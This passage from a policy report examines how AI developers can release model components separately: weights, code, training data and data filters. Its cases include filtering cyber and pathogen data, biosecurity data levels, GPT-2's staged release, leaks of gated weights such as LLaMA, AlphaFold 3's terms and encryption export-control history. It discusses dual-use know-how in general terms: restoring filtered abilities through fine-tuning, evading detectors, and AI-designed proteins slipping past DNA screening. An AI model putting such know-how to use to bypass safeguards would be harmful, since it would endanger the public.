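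The 9.5 points look more important by Moonshot's own standard. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes the company's aim of not releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". K3.1 Pro falls just short of V4.1-Flash, but would have beaten it without the filter. If V4.1-Flash was then the best open-weight model at such tasks, the filter would have moved K3.1 Pro from L2 to L1 under DeepSeek's later policy. Moonshot also says the model trails closed models that have been public for at least three months.

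But the same figures show how quickly the baseline rises. When K3 came out in July, a joint assessment (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026) found it significantly worse at hacking than the newest closed models. About three months later, its filtered successor solved well over twice as many of Moonshot's tasks as K3 had.

A before-and-after score does not measure how easily someone could restore the missing ability. OpenAI's extra training on hacking challenges barely improved gpt-oss, but that result is a poor guide because gpt-oss had not lost any ability to a filter. Removing more of the ability is not clearly desirable either. Moonshot argues that open models help organisations find flaws in old software that rarely gets a security review, and a model that can't recognise an exploitable flaw is also less useful for this work. The comparison is still valuable because it measures the filter's effect,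 and other developers could report it too.

### Biosecurity data levels

If hazardous data can undo a filter, another approach is to control the data before any developer gets it. Bloomfield and colleagues propose five biosecurity data levels (BDLs), which classify pathogen data by what an AI system could learn from it. The name resembles that of laboratory biosafety levels, but the two scales do not correspond.

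| Level | What the data could teach an AI system | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | Open |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with logs, download limits and a stated purpose |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics spread between species, survive outside a host or escape detection | Verified identity, hardware keys and watermarked data |
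| BDL-3 | How viruses likely to infect humans spread, cause disease or resist immunity and medicines | Approval of the intended use, in a secure environment |
| BDL-4 | What makes potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than their known natural forms | Screening in advance, in a secure environment with the closest monitoring |

The secure environment is a computer system to which approved researchers send their code. The data stays inside, and only results that pass a check can leave. If a researcher trains a model there on highly hazardous data, the system should also block the export of the model's weights. Restrictions on the weights would then depend on how hazardous the data is, a link that most release policies lack.

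Bloomfield and colleagues want an independent Pathogen Data Board to write clear rules for everyone, including privately funded laboratories. The rules would cover only new data. Scientists would classify their data before collecting it, and a committee would review the classification by a guaranteed deadline, with a right of appeal. They designed this system partly in response to the US National Institutes of Health, where committees can take months to decide on requests for genetic data and researchers have little chance to appeal.

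The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards* estimates that only about 1% of biological data would face restrictions. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reported that more than 100 researchers had endorsed the framework. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) says they endorsed a general appeal to prevent misuse, which is weaker support for the framework's particular levels.

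The proposal would do little about models like Evo 2, because most of the BDL-1 data that its developers excluded is already public. It makes more sense for new experimental results at the higher levels, because these are expensive to produce and few people have them. The levels are based on the assumption that a model learns more from such results than from genetic sequences alone. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models predict how well a virus will do from sequences alone, and say they would have to revise the levels if this proved common.

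Maiwald and colleagues offer some support for controlling data. Their models did well on a family of viruses mainly when they had been trained on data from that family, and data from other families did not readily make up for its absence. Withholding a particular kind of data might therefore keep a model from gaining the matching ability. The evidence is not fully independent, because Aaron Maiwald and Oliver Crook worked on both papers.

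Controls could also slow medical research. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) examines how the levels would have worked in the first weeks of that pandemic. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions on data about any pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak. This helps once officials recognise the outbreak, but the most useful data may be from older work on related viruses, which researchers would want before anyone declares an exception. The exception would need to cover relatives of the pathogen and take effect very quickly.

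If the data needed to restore a dangerous ability is hard to get, developers have less reason to withhold the weights of models trained on filtered data, which could benefit open models considerably. But this works only if the main research countries adopt similar rules, since one public copy of the data would be enough to undo the protection.

### Four things to publish

"Publishing the training data" sounds like a single decision, but a developer that filters its data has at least four to make:

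| What the developer publishes | What others can do with it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The filtered corpus | Repeat the training, look for bias or for hazards that the filter missed | May contain copyrighted or personal material |
| The filter | Measure its errors, use it on other data | Can also find hazardous documents for someone who wants them |
| The list of removed items | Check whether the filter removed too much | Points directly to the hazardous material |
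| A summary of sources | See roughly where the data came from | Too vague to check the filter or repeat the training |

Safety is a weak reason to keep a filtered corpus private, because the developer has already tried to remove the hazardous material. Copyright and privacy are stronger reasons, since a filter for weapons knowledge doesn't remove novels or home addresses. These reasons also apply to different amounts of data. Copyright may cover much of a web corpus, privacy concerns particular records, and even a deliberately overcautious safety filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed less than a tenth of the documents. A developer that withholds a whole corpus on safety grounds should therefore have to explain why it can't publish the rest.

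If copyright prevents a developer from publishing its corpus, it can publish instructions for rebuilding the corpus from its sources. These instructions become less useful as websites change or disappear, so training is harder to repeat from them than from the data itself. US guidance for federally funded research makes similar compromises. As the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) describes it, researchers should use open repositories that also respect privacy and protect data according to its sensitivity.

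The list of removed items is the most useful of the four for checking a filter and the most dangerous to publish. Withholding it achieves little if the original corpus and the filter are both public, because anyone could run the filter on the corpus and recover the list. The four decisions therefore have to be made together, as they do for other components. Sometimes there is also no secret to keep. *When biomedical discovery faces data barriers* describes Evo 2's corpus, which combines genomes from many existing databases, and the model's developers stated which viruses they left out. Hiding the corpus would prevent scientists from checking the developers' work without making those viruses any harder to find.

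Researchers have handled these choices differently. O'Brien and colleagues published their models, filtering code and training data, but withheld the dataset of filtered documents as a precaution. They thought the models were safe to share because existing ones were stronger. Maiwald and colleagues withheld their weights, datasets and fine-tuning code, though they described their methods in detail and had used only public sources. They regarded even their main finding as potentially hazardous, but published it because it showed that developers need other safeguards. Both decisions seem reasonable, but the two groups had no common standard to follow.

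Companies have usually disclosed little about how they filter training data. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that several leading developers mentioned filtering for harmful content, but none gave precise details of what they had removed, how much, by what method, or how they had judged the results. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the filtering was careful. Neither the summary of sources that EU law requires nor the Open Source AI Definition would resolve this. The definition's drafters disputed whether developers must share the data at all.

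A developer could disclose more about its filtering without exposing any hazardous document. It could state what it tried to remove, the share it removed at each stage of training, the filter's error rates on a labelled sample, and the results of training with and without the filter. Comparing those results is expensive because it requires a second training run. A comparison on smaller models would cost less, but it could understate the effect, since Maiwald and colleagues found that filtering hurts larger models more. Approved auditors could examine the list of removed items in the kind of secure environment that Bloomfield and colleagues propose for pathogen data.

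A private corpus may not stay entirely private once people can use the model trained on it. *Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models* (2026) examines how someone who sees only Evo 2's outputs might recover sequences from its training data. Filtering has an advantage over secrecy here because a model can't reproduce a document it wasn't trained on.

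## Conditions that can be attached to a release

A developer that doesn't want to publish a component outright can give only some people access, delay publication, or publish it with restrictions. The table lists seven such conditions. They differ most in whether they still restrict people after a copy has left the developer.

| Condition | Components it suits | Who enforces it | Effect once a copy has left |
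|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Any, especially weights | The developer | None after the delay ends |
| Staged release | Weights, by size or by type of access | The developer | None for stages already public |
| Gated download | Weights, datasets | Whoever approves the recipients | Depends on every recipient |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Weights | The operator of the service | The weights stay put, but outputs leave |
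| Secure research environment | Hazardous data, weights | The operator of the environment | Only checked results leave |
| Licence terms | Any except tacit knowledge | Courts and hosting platforms, if the developer complains | Still binding on paper, but hard to enforce against unknown people |
| Support for defenders | Detectors, sample outputs, early access to a model | Nobody needs to | Continues to help |

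With hosted fine-tuning, customers upload data and use the resulting model without receiving its weights. This addresses the main weakness of filtered training data, because anyone who wants to restore the missing knowledge must send the hazardous text to the operator, who can refuse to train on it.

Support for defenders is the only condition that still works after a leak, because it protects the targets of attacks instead of controlling copies of the model. But Thinking Machines points out that defenders learn by working with capable models, and that each expansion of access also adds people who could misuse those models. The company suggests expanding access in stages, starting with monitored API access, hosted fine-tuning and vetted defenders. It also wants the stages to be short, because what defenders learn from one model soon goes out of date.

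### GPT-2's four sizes

OpenAI tried staged release, which widens access step by step, with GPT-2 in 2019. It announced in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it had trained the model on 40 gigabytes of internet text and, fearing malicious use, would publish only a much smaller version. It also withheld the training dataset and the model's code at first, according to Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019). The larger sizes followed over nine months.

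| Month in 2019 | Weights published | What OpenAI published with them |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from larger versions, a simple detector of GPT-2 text |
| August | 774 million | A technical report, a model agreement for sharing weights between organisations |
| November | 1.5 billion | Code, a better detector |

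*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the process, explains that the time between releases of successive model sizes was meant for studying risks and benefits. Four research organisations examined the full model before its release. Cornell University surveyed people on how credible they found GPT-2's text, and the three larger versions scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of ten. OpenAI treated the small final increase as a reason to publish. This was a marginal-risk test with OpenAI's own previous release as the baseline, so it has the weakness described earlier. The final increase was only 0.19 points, but the last two totalled 0.84.

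Researchers at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist positions. OpenAI's new detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, but the company had estimated that a working system would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. OpenAI published the detector to help researchers, while accepting that this would also help people evade it. By November, the company had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

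By then, holding back the last stage protected very little. OpenAI had already spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. In August, two graduate students at Brown University and their colleagues released the weights of their own 1.5-billion-weight version. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, argued that OpenAI's strategy relied on the model being difficult to replicate. According to the encyclopedia article *GPT 2*, their cloud computing cost about $50,000, and a public reconstruction of the training text, OpenWebText, appeared at the same time. OpenAI had described its methods well enough for others to rebuild both the weights and the training text it was withholding. It released the final stage more than two months later, partly to give other developers a complete example of a staged release.

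The Allen Institute for AI (now Ai2) and the University of Washington followed the example by staging the release of their model Grover, and Hugging Face adopted a similar approach. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual process but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

### From stages of size to stages of access

Developers now more often stage access to a single model, usually by offering an API before the weights. Compared with GPT-2's approach, this lets the developer test the model it plans to publish, instead of guessing from a smaller one, and change its mind at any stage before the last.

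The most specific advice on release conditions is in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), a University of California, Berkeley adaptation of voluntary US risk-management guidance to large general-purpose models. It recommends that developers who want to publish the weights of a model near or above the frontier first offer the model without its weights, and publish the weights only if no substantial harm has emerged over a sufficient period of testing and use. It also recommends the longest and deepest evaluations for models above the frontier.

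The profile doesn't define "sufficient", and practice varies widely. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages over almost nine months, while Moonshot AI published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights 12 days after opening its API. Solaiman estimates that substantial research on a system's social effects generally takes weeks, months or sometimes years. Twelve days without a scandal is weak evidence of safety, because it mostly reflects how quickly people report problems.

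Even a long API stage without incidents would provide little evidence about some of the risks. API users work behind filters and know that the operator may be watching, so the people a developer worries about most have good reason to wait for the download. The stage does help find flaws that ordinary users run into. Guardrail-free evaluation and hostile fine-tuning, like OpenAI's with gpt-oss, provide better evidence about the weights, and a standard should require them before the last stage even if the earlier stages were uneventful.

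Barrett and colleagues also consider it appropriate to compare a planned open-weight model with other open-weight models when deciding whether it is near the frontier, so the baseline again moves as new models are released. They cite xAI's Grok-1 as an actual example of a staged release that ended with public weights, but they don't know what safety testing xAI did between stages. Without published criteria for moving to the next stage, a staged release may do no more than delay public access to the weights.

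### LLaMA and the arithmetic of gating

Gated access limits a component to approved people or institutions. Meta gave full access to OPT-175B, a model that preceded LLaMA, only to researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry laboratories, for non-commercial work. For LLaMA, in February 2023, Meta required approval only for the weights. It released the inference code to everyone and published a paper that described the architecture and the public sources of the training data. When the weights leaked about a week later, anyone who downloaded them already had access to everything else needed to run the model, apart from hardware.

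Within months, Meta changed course, and in July 2023 it offered the weights of Llama 2 to almost anyone who accepted its licence, including most businesses. In 2022, Stability AI planned to offer its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service before publishing the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days, according to Solaiman.

Some simple arithmetic shows why gating a download is so fragile. Suppose that a developer sends a file to n people and that each independently has a probability p of leaking it. The chance of at least one leak is

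1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each of 500 recipients has an independent 0.1% chance of a breach, the chance of at least one breach is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%. With 50 recipients it is about 5%, and with 2,000 it is 86%. A developer that wanted to keep the risk below 5% could approve at most 51 people.

The probabilities are invented, and recipients' risks are neither independent nor equal. Recipients share computers. If all 500 used one university cluster with a 0.1% chance of a break-in, and the file could leak only that way, the overall risk would also be 0.1%. Recipients also differ. If 499 of them would never leak the file and one had a 50% chance of doing so, the average risk would still be 0.1%, but the overall risk would be 50%. Finding that one person would help more than making everyone else slightly more careful. A shared cause can also raise everyone's risk at once, such as a flaw in the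 approval process that lets in a group of people who intend to leak the file.

The formula also does not include time. If 0.1% is the chance per year, and 500 people keep the file for five years, the risk rises to 92%. Requiring recipients to delete the file when their project ends would therefore reduce the risk, if they comply.

Solaiman calls gating unreliable for downloadable systems because researchers share them within their own circles, but she still regards it as a barrier. Gating can delay the spread of a component, which is useful if the component will soon be harmless or public anyway. For a component that must stay private for years, a secure environment is much better because the number of people who hold a copy doesn't grow with the number of users.

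### AlphaFold 3's separate terms

AlphaFold 3, a model from Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs, predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins and other biological molecules. When it appeared in May 2024, scientists could use it only through a web server. The company said this restriction balanced research access with its commercial interests, according to a *Nature* report reposted by Human Progress; Isomorphic Labs was using the model to discover drugs. Scientists objected that they could not reproduce the results. Dunbrack, a researcher who had urged *Nature* not to publish the paper without the code, told GEN, a biotechnology news outlet, that the lack of availability was "a big step backwards".

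Google DeepMind released the code that November and set different terms for the weights, a compromise that VentureBeat called a "middle path". The terms have since moved further apart:

| Component | May 2024 | November 2024 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference code | Private | Public, for non-commercial use | Public under Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use |
| Weights | Private | On request, for academic scientists | On request, for non-commercial organisations |
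| Web server | Open for non-commercial use, with limits | The same | The same |

Google DeepMind sets out the conditions on the AlphaFold 3 weights in its request form. Applicants must give an organisational email address and a website that confirms their organisation exists, and Google decides at its sole discretion, usually within three working days. Recipients can share the weights only inside their organisation and can't use the model's predictions to train a similar one. Every file contains an identifier unique to the request, so Google could trace a leaked copy to the person who asked for it, which should discourage careless sharing. Boston University keeps the software on its shared computing cluster but sends users to Google for the weights.

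AlphaFold 3 is the clearest of the three cases for component-level release, because its code and weights have had different terms for two years and the developer could loosen one without the other. It is less useful as a model for safety, because the published rules are about commerce. They would exclude a drug company with excellent security and admit a government laboratory in any country, although Google could refuse such a laboratory. Google's later terms for AlphaGenome, a model of DNA, are looser. They also limit the weights to non-commercial use, but recipients may share and adapt them under certain conditions, according to a copy of the terms at ScanCode LicenseDB.

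### Managed access to biological tools

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit security organisation, has worked out a version of gating that does start from misuse. It had earlier explored access controls and built-in protections in Carter, Wheeler and colleagues (2024), in *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools*. Its newer proposal, by Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, draws on interviews with people who develop, fund or study such tools. It has four risk levels:

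| Level | Example | Who may download the full model | Who may use it through an API | Resharing the download |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Predicts whether proteins interact | Anyone | Anyone | Allowed |
| 2 | General model of proteins or genomes, without laboratory validation | People with a verified affiliation | Anyone | Only with others who would qualify |
| 3 | Designs variants of a gene-therapy virus that evade immunity | The same, with a reason to use it | People with a verified affiliation | Forbidden |
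| 4 | Trained on dangerous pathogens and validated with new experiments | The same, with a specific project that needs it | The same, with a reason to use it | Forbidden |

The rule in each API cell is the same as the download rule one level lower. Carter and Butchello justify the less strict rule for API access by the operator's ability to monitor use and keep safeguards in place. Even counting queries can reveal unusual behaviour.

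At level 2, an automated check of an email address and some evidence of affiliation would be enough. At level 3, someone would verify the applicant's identity, perhaps by video call, and look for publications or other links to science. At level 4, they would also check project plans, for instance through grant documents or a colleague. Companies that make DNA to order often do more than this when a customer wants a sequence resembling a pathogen's.

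Carter and Butchello treat code, data and weights as separate places to control access. The code alone may satisfy a journal's reviewers, and a developer may publish code and data together if few people can afford the training. If the data is private, controlling access to it also controls access to the model. However, their four levels apply only to the complete model or an API. They say a platform could set different criteria for each component but don't specify those criteria, which Seger and colleagues wanted a standard to supply.

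Microsoft and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science set up tiered access to data and tools from a study of whether AI-designed proteins could get past the screening of DNA orders. The researchers had judged that some of the materials could help people evade the screening.

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) is planning a platform where access to its data and tools depends on their potential for misuse, and NTI is exploring a platform of its own. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a University of Virginia post, treats NTI's scheme and the biosecurity data levels as complementary, because NTI's scheme controls the tools and the data levels control the data that makes those tools dangerous.

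### Do licences restrain malicious users?

No one seems to have directly tested whether licence terms prevent misuse, and the indirect evidence is discouraging. LLaMA's terms forbade sharing the weights, but somebody with access apparently shared them anyway. Anyone who then downloaded the leaked file had never agreed to the terms. A criminal who uses a model to attack people already risks prison, so the threat of breaching a licence adds almost no deterrent.

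Some developers write safety conditions into licences. BLOOM, a language model built by an international research project, was released under a Responsible AI License that bans various kinds of misuse, and Meta has published acceptable-use policies for its models. Permissive licences such as OpenMDW impose no such limits.

These terms do affect people who have something to lose. A cloud company, a university or a platform such as Hugging Face can respond to a complaint, and a clear ban gives it a reason to remove a customer or a file. Terms may also make approved recipients more careful. In the earlier example, if a signed agreement halved each of the 500 recipients' chances of leaking the file, the overall risk of a leak would fall from 39% to 22%. Carter and Butchello suggest real signatures instead of a click for higher-risk tools, and clauses that require users to keep safeguards in place.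 They also found that there is no standard licence for managed access to biological tools, so small developers have to pay for their own lawyers.

A standard should therefore count licence terms as support for gating but disregard them when estimating what malicious people will do with public weights. The terms also have a drawback, as AlphaFold 3's ban on using its predictions to train similar models restrains honest scientists far more effectively than anyone else.

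### Who fails the checks

Vetting can also harm honest researchers. Carter and Butchello warn that measures of legitimacy tend to favour established, well-funded institutions over new, unconventional or poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. Their evidence comes from interviews, not measured refusal rates, but it is easy to see how the checks could have this effect. A scientist at a new laboratory may lack an institutional email address, a long publication record, a grant and well-known references, all of which a malicious employee of a famous university would have.

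Several inexpensive measures could reduce bias in who gets access. Google accepts a LinkedIn page or a company listing if an organisation has no website. Carter and Butchello would let applicants explain an unusual affiliation, and one of their interviewees wanted a person rather than software to assess these explanations. The API discount and free access also help. Developers could publish their refusal rates by country and type of institution and let applicants appeal, which would show whether the bias is large.

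Vetting also burdens small developers. Checks at levels 3 and 4 need trained staff for as long as the tool is available, and an academic group may lose its only suitable person when a contract ends. A shared platform would spread the cost, but users would have to trust whoever runs it. Some foreign scientists might avoid a platform run by the US government, and one interviewee mentioned researchers who feared that revealing their interests could expose them to funding cuts or intimidation.

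### A worked release decision

The following example was written for this report. A company has a model that designs proteins to bind to a chosen target. The training data were public protein structures and 30,000 of the company's own laboratory measurements, including 2,000 of proteins on the surface of human viruses. The model produces new designs that work in the laboratory, so the company places it at NTI's level 3. Repeating the training would cost $80,000. The company makes its release decisions on 1 January 2027 and sets a date for reviewing each one.

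| Component | Public | Vetted researchers | Auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Withhold, because nobody can recall a download. July 2027 | API with hosted fine-tuning, because the company can inspect uploaded data. April 2027 | Full use on the company's servers, to test without filters. April 2027 |
| Architecture and inference code | Publish, because reviewers need it and it does little alone. January 2028 | Same as public, because they need no more. January 2028 | Add the version history, to confirm which code the company runs. July 2027 |
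| Training code and settings | Withhold until the company has tested what they produce with public data. April 2027 | Share under a signed agreement, for replication. July 2027 | Share, to repeat the company's test. April 2027 |
| 28,000 other measurements | Publish, because they help unrelated research. January 2028 | Same as public, because a second version would add nothing. January 2028 | Add the sorting records, to look for mislabelled viral data. April 2027 |
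| 2,000 viral measurements | Withhold, because they could improve other models. January 2028 | Secure environment, because approved projects need analysis but not copies. July 2027 | Secure environment, to check the hazard rating. July 2027 |
| Filter code | Publish a description only, because the code would help people evade it. July 2027 | Withhold, because their projects don't need it. July 2027 | Share, to look for ways around it. April 2027 |

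The components in each column have to be judged together. If the public also received the training code, anyone with $80,000 could use it to train a model on public structures and the 28,000 measurements. That is harmless only if the resulting model is much worse at designing viral proteins than the original. If the April test shows that it is nearly as good, the viral measurements contribute little, and the company has to reconsider the whole public column. Giving the training code to anyone with the money to use it would then be as risky as giving them the weights. The 28,000 measurements would be public before the April test, so the company should run the test earlier, before publishing them.

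The researchers' column has a similar gap, because they receive the training code as a file. If each of the 40 recipients has a 0.1% chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak is about 4%. The company accepts this risk for the code but would not accept it for the viral measurements, which could improve other developers' models as well as its own.

A review can loosen a restriction or stop future access, but once a component is public, a review can affect only later versions. Review dates are earliest where a test will soon provide an answer. Events such as a leak, a serious flaw in the filter, or a rival's release of similar viral measurements should also trigger an immediate review. If nobody carries out a review on time, the restriction should stay in place, because publication can't be undone.

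## Precedents in export control and official secrecy

Like the company in that example, governments have for decades set separate terms for different parts of the same technology when they consider it dangerous. The United States once let anyone take a printed computer program abroad but required a licence to send the same program on a disk, and the main missile-making countries restrict the export of complete rocket stages more tightly than that of rocket fuel. Most of these systems are export controls, under which a seller needs a government licence before sending an item abroad. Their history is useful because people had strong reasons to get around these distinctions, and sometimes did so quickly.

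### Encryption on paper and on disk

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s, the US government treated encryption software as a munition, because its spread would make foreign messages harder for American intelligence agencies to read. The Commerce Department took over control of non-military encryption at the end of 1996. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List to the Commerce Control* (1996), which set the department's terms, distinguished source code, the text that programmers write and read, from object code, the compiled version that a computer runs.

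| Form of encryption | Terms from December 1996 |
|---|---|
| Source code printed in a book | No licence |
| The same source code on a disk or website | Licence for every country except Canada, even if the code was already public |
| Compiled mass-market software | Could leave the special controls after a one-time review, which might take seven days for 40-bit keys |
| Products with keys of up to 56 bits | Exempt until the end of 1998 if the maker promised to work towards products that let officials recover messages under legal authority |
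| Most other products | Case-by-case licence |

Finding a 40-bit key by trying every possibility takes up to 2⁴⁰ attempts, or about 1.1 trillion. A 56-bit key takes up to 2¹⁶ = 65,536 times as many. Anyone could check the length of a key, so officials had a simple measure of a product's strength. AI models have no similar measure, and their dangerous abilities only show up in tests. A programmer could also lengthen the key far more easily in source code than in a compiled program, which may be one reason the rule was stricter about electronic source code.

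The bureau's stated aim was to control what software could do, regardless of the ideas it conveyed. But a printed program can do the same things once someone has typed it in. Philip Karn challenged the distinction between printed and electronic code in 1994 by asking the State Department about *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier. Officials replied that the book needed no licence, but that a disk containing the source code from its fifth part was a "defense article". In *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia accepted the distinction because Karn had conceded that using the printed code took more time and effort. In the notation used earlier, the book and the disk led to the same capability k, but c(k, S) was higher for the book.

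Only one person has to do the work of turning printed code back into a digital file, however. In 1997, activists bought the source code of PGP 5, a popular encryption program, as 12 printed volumes and took the 6,000 pages to Norway to scan them. According to The Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned*, they considered this perfectly legal. By then, a copy of the program had already appeared on a Dutch server, although the American website that offered it tried to block foreign downloads.

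Printing the weights of a large modern model would be impractical. At 500 numbers to a page, microgpt's weights would fill nine pages and Kimi K3.1 Pro's would fill 5.6 billion. But a developer that withholds the weights and publishes a full recipe relies on the same kind of barrier. The cost of training keeps the weights out of circulation only until someone pays it and publishes the result, as happened with GPT-2.

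### When comparable products exist abroad

US export rules normally include a test of foreign availability. Under the Commerce Department's version, an exporter can challenge a control by showing that foreign sources already offer items of comparable quality in large enough quantities to make the control ineffective. President Clinton exempted encryption controls from this test. He determined that exports could cause harm even where comparable foreign products existed, and that courts could not review the facts without exposing classified information.

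Karn had argued that people abroad could already get his code through the internet and other sources. The judge refused to examine this, calling it a matter of foreign policy, but added that lifting the restriction would make more encryption products available to foreign intelligence targets. This argument has some merit, because a program that few foreigners had heard of was less of a threat to American spying than one built into ordinary office computers. However, nobody outside the government could check how much difference the control made, just as outsiders cannot check DeepSeek's unpublished safety margins.

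Developers try to measure comparable quality, one of the test's three parts, with reference models. Availability, another part, depends on having the hardware to run a model as well as being able to download it. The quantity requirement hardly matters for AI because a single public copy of a model can supply everyone. With machine tools, an export control might remain largely effective despite a few foreign machines, since each buyer needs one.

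### Bernstein v. Department of Justice

Daniel Bernstein objected to the line that export rules drew between encryption, which they controlled, and one-way hash functions, which they did not. A one-way hash function turns an input into a fixed-length output from which nobody can feasibly work out the input. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Bernstein wrote Snuffle, a program of less than four printed pages that turns a hash function into an encryption system. He left the hash function out, so Snuffle could not encrypt anything by itself, but many such functions were public, and people could add one to get a working encryption system.

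Bernstein meant this partly to show that the rules were absurd. Hash functions have many harmless uses, such as detecting errors in files, so restricting them would have done a lot of harm. Restricting Snuffle would have achieved little, because a competent programmer who knew the idea could have rewritten it. A standard for AI components could easily have the same problem with short pieces of training code.

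The State Department first told Bernstein that he needed a licence for the source code, his academic paper and a set of instructions in English. It later dropped its claim to the paper. He sued in 1995, and two of three appeal judges agreed with him in the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999). They held that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint, a restriction on speech before publication, for three reasons taken together:

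- It applied directly to scientific expression, because cryptographers use source code much as mathematicians use equations.
- Officials could refuse a licence whenever an export seemed inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, with no more specific criteria.
- Applicants had no firm deadline for a final decision and could not appeal to a court. Officials had 90 days to decide or refer the case to the President, who had no time limit.

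The government replied that source code, unlike a recipe or blueprint, can control a computer. The majority thought a text should not lose its protection just because it is also useful to a machine. Judge Nelson pointed out in dissent that most people want encryption code in order to use it and have no interest in discussing it.

The majority's argument seems at least as strong for training code as it was for Snuffle. Nelson's objection is stronger for weights, because nobody writes them for other people to read and most people who download them want to run the model. Researchers do study weights, but that may not be enough to make publishing them a form of speech. The majority stressed that its decision was narrow and expressed no opinion on object code, and weights are more like object code than source code.

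The ruling also lasted less than five months. In September 1999, the Ninth Circuit withdrew it so that a larger panel could rehear the case (*Daniel Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, 1999). The government then loosened its rules, and the court sent the case back in April 2000 without ruling again on the constitutional question. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too burdensome, but lost in 2003 because he lacked standing to sue.

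*Bernstein* is not a binding precedent, although people often cite it as having established that code is speech. A better authority is *Junger v. Daley*, brought by a law professor who wanted to post encryption programs on his website. The lower court had found source code not expressive enough for constitutional protection, according to the Sixth Circuit's opinion. The appeal judges disagreed in April 2000 and held unanimously that the First Amendment protects source code, according to the AAUP, an association of American professors that had supported Junger.

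These cases concern government licences. A company or industry body can adopt strict release standards without violating the First Amendment. But if a US government agency turned such standards into a licensing system, the system would be easier to defend with clear criteria, deadlines and access to a court.

### From paper and disk to public and private

In January 2000, the Bureau of Export Administration eased the controls on encryption source code, partly to take account of open-source software development. Its successor, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), now places public encryption source code outside the export rules, under the regulation in *Encryption items*. The publisher has to notify the government only if the code uses "non-standard cryptography", which generally means unpublished methods that no recognised standards body has approved. *Commerce Eases Encryption Export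 Controls Reporting Requirements* describes the 2021 change that ended most other notifications.

Object code is exempt too if the matching source code is public and meets the same conditions. But a product does not become exempt just because it contains public code. BIS's *Encryption items not subject to the EAR* treats the product as a new item to be assessed as a whole.

The rules therefore depend on whether source code is public, and no longer on whether it is on paper or on a disk. This makes sense for code that is already circulating, since restricting another copy achieves little. But it is a poor model for a release standard because it leaves the decision to publish entirely to the developer, who can escape the rule by publishing. US controls on AI weights contain a similar exemption.

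Exporters can still put controlled software online if they take precautions. For certain products, BIS's *Export of encryption source code and object code software* requires a system that checks whether a foreign request comes from a government internet address, tells the recipient about the export rules, and makes the recipient confirm that the software is not for a government user. This is a very weak form of gated access, because a foreign intelligence officer using a home internet connection could pass all the checks by lying.

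The old controls harmed legitimate users long after they had stopped restraining anyone. American companies had built products with deliberately weak "export-grade" encryption, and some servers kept supporting it for compatibility. In 2015, researchers published an attack called Logjam that forced vulnerable connections to use 512-bit export-grade keys, which an attacker could then break. It initially affected 8.4% of the million most popular web domains. An AI developer that publishes a deliberately weakened model should likewise expect people to keep using it for years, even where the full version would be safer.

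### Hacking tools and the people who need them

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of countries that agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods to control. Its decisions do not bind its members, who put them into effect through their own laws. In 2013, Britain and France persuaded the group, which then had 41 members, to add tools for breaking into computers. According to Hinck (2018), in *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*, they did so after the Arab Spring revealed that repressive governments were using Western software to spy on dissidents.

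The group defined intrusion software as software designed to avoid detection or defeat a device's protections, and to extract data or make a program carry out outside instructions. The control list covered the technical knowledge needed to develop this software and the systems that create, deliver or command it, such as the toolkits that companies sell to police and spies. It did not cover the software itself.

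The export controls on intrusion software were meant to separate commercial spying from ordinary security work, but researchers and companies objected that the two used much of the same material. Researchers often show that a flaw is real by writing an exploit, a piece of code that takes advantage of it. The control on technical knowledge could cover these exploits, as well as programs that find flaws automatically. Security companies also said that the definition of intrusion software included legitimate products that change how a system runs in order to protect it.

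The United States' 2015 proposal to implement the controls made these problems worse. BIS said that researchers might need a licence to send an exploit abroad or even to share one with a foreign national. The proposal also removed exemptions for widely sold products and offered none for security research. Published information would still have been exempt, but researchers often report a flaw privately so that the maker can fix it before criminals find out. The proposal could therefore have required a licence to report a flaw privately but not to publish it.

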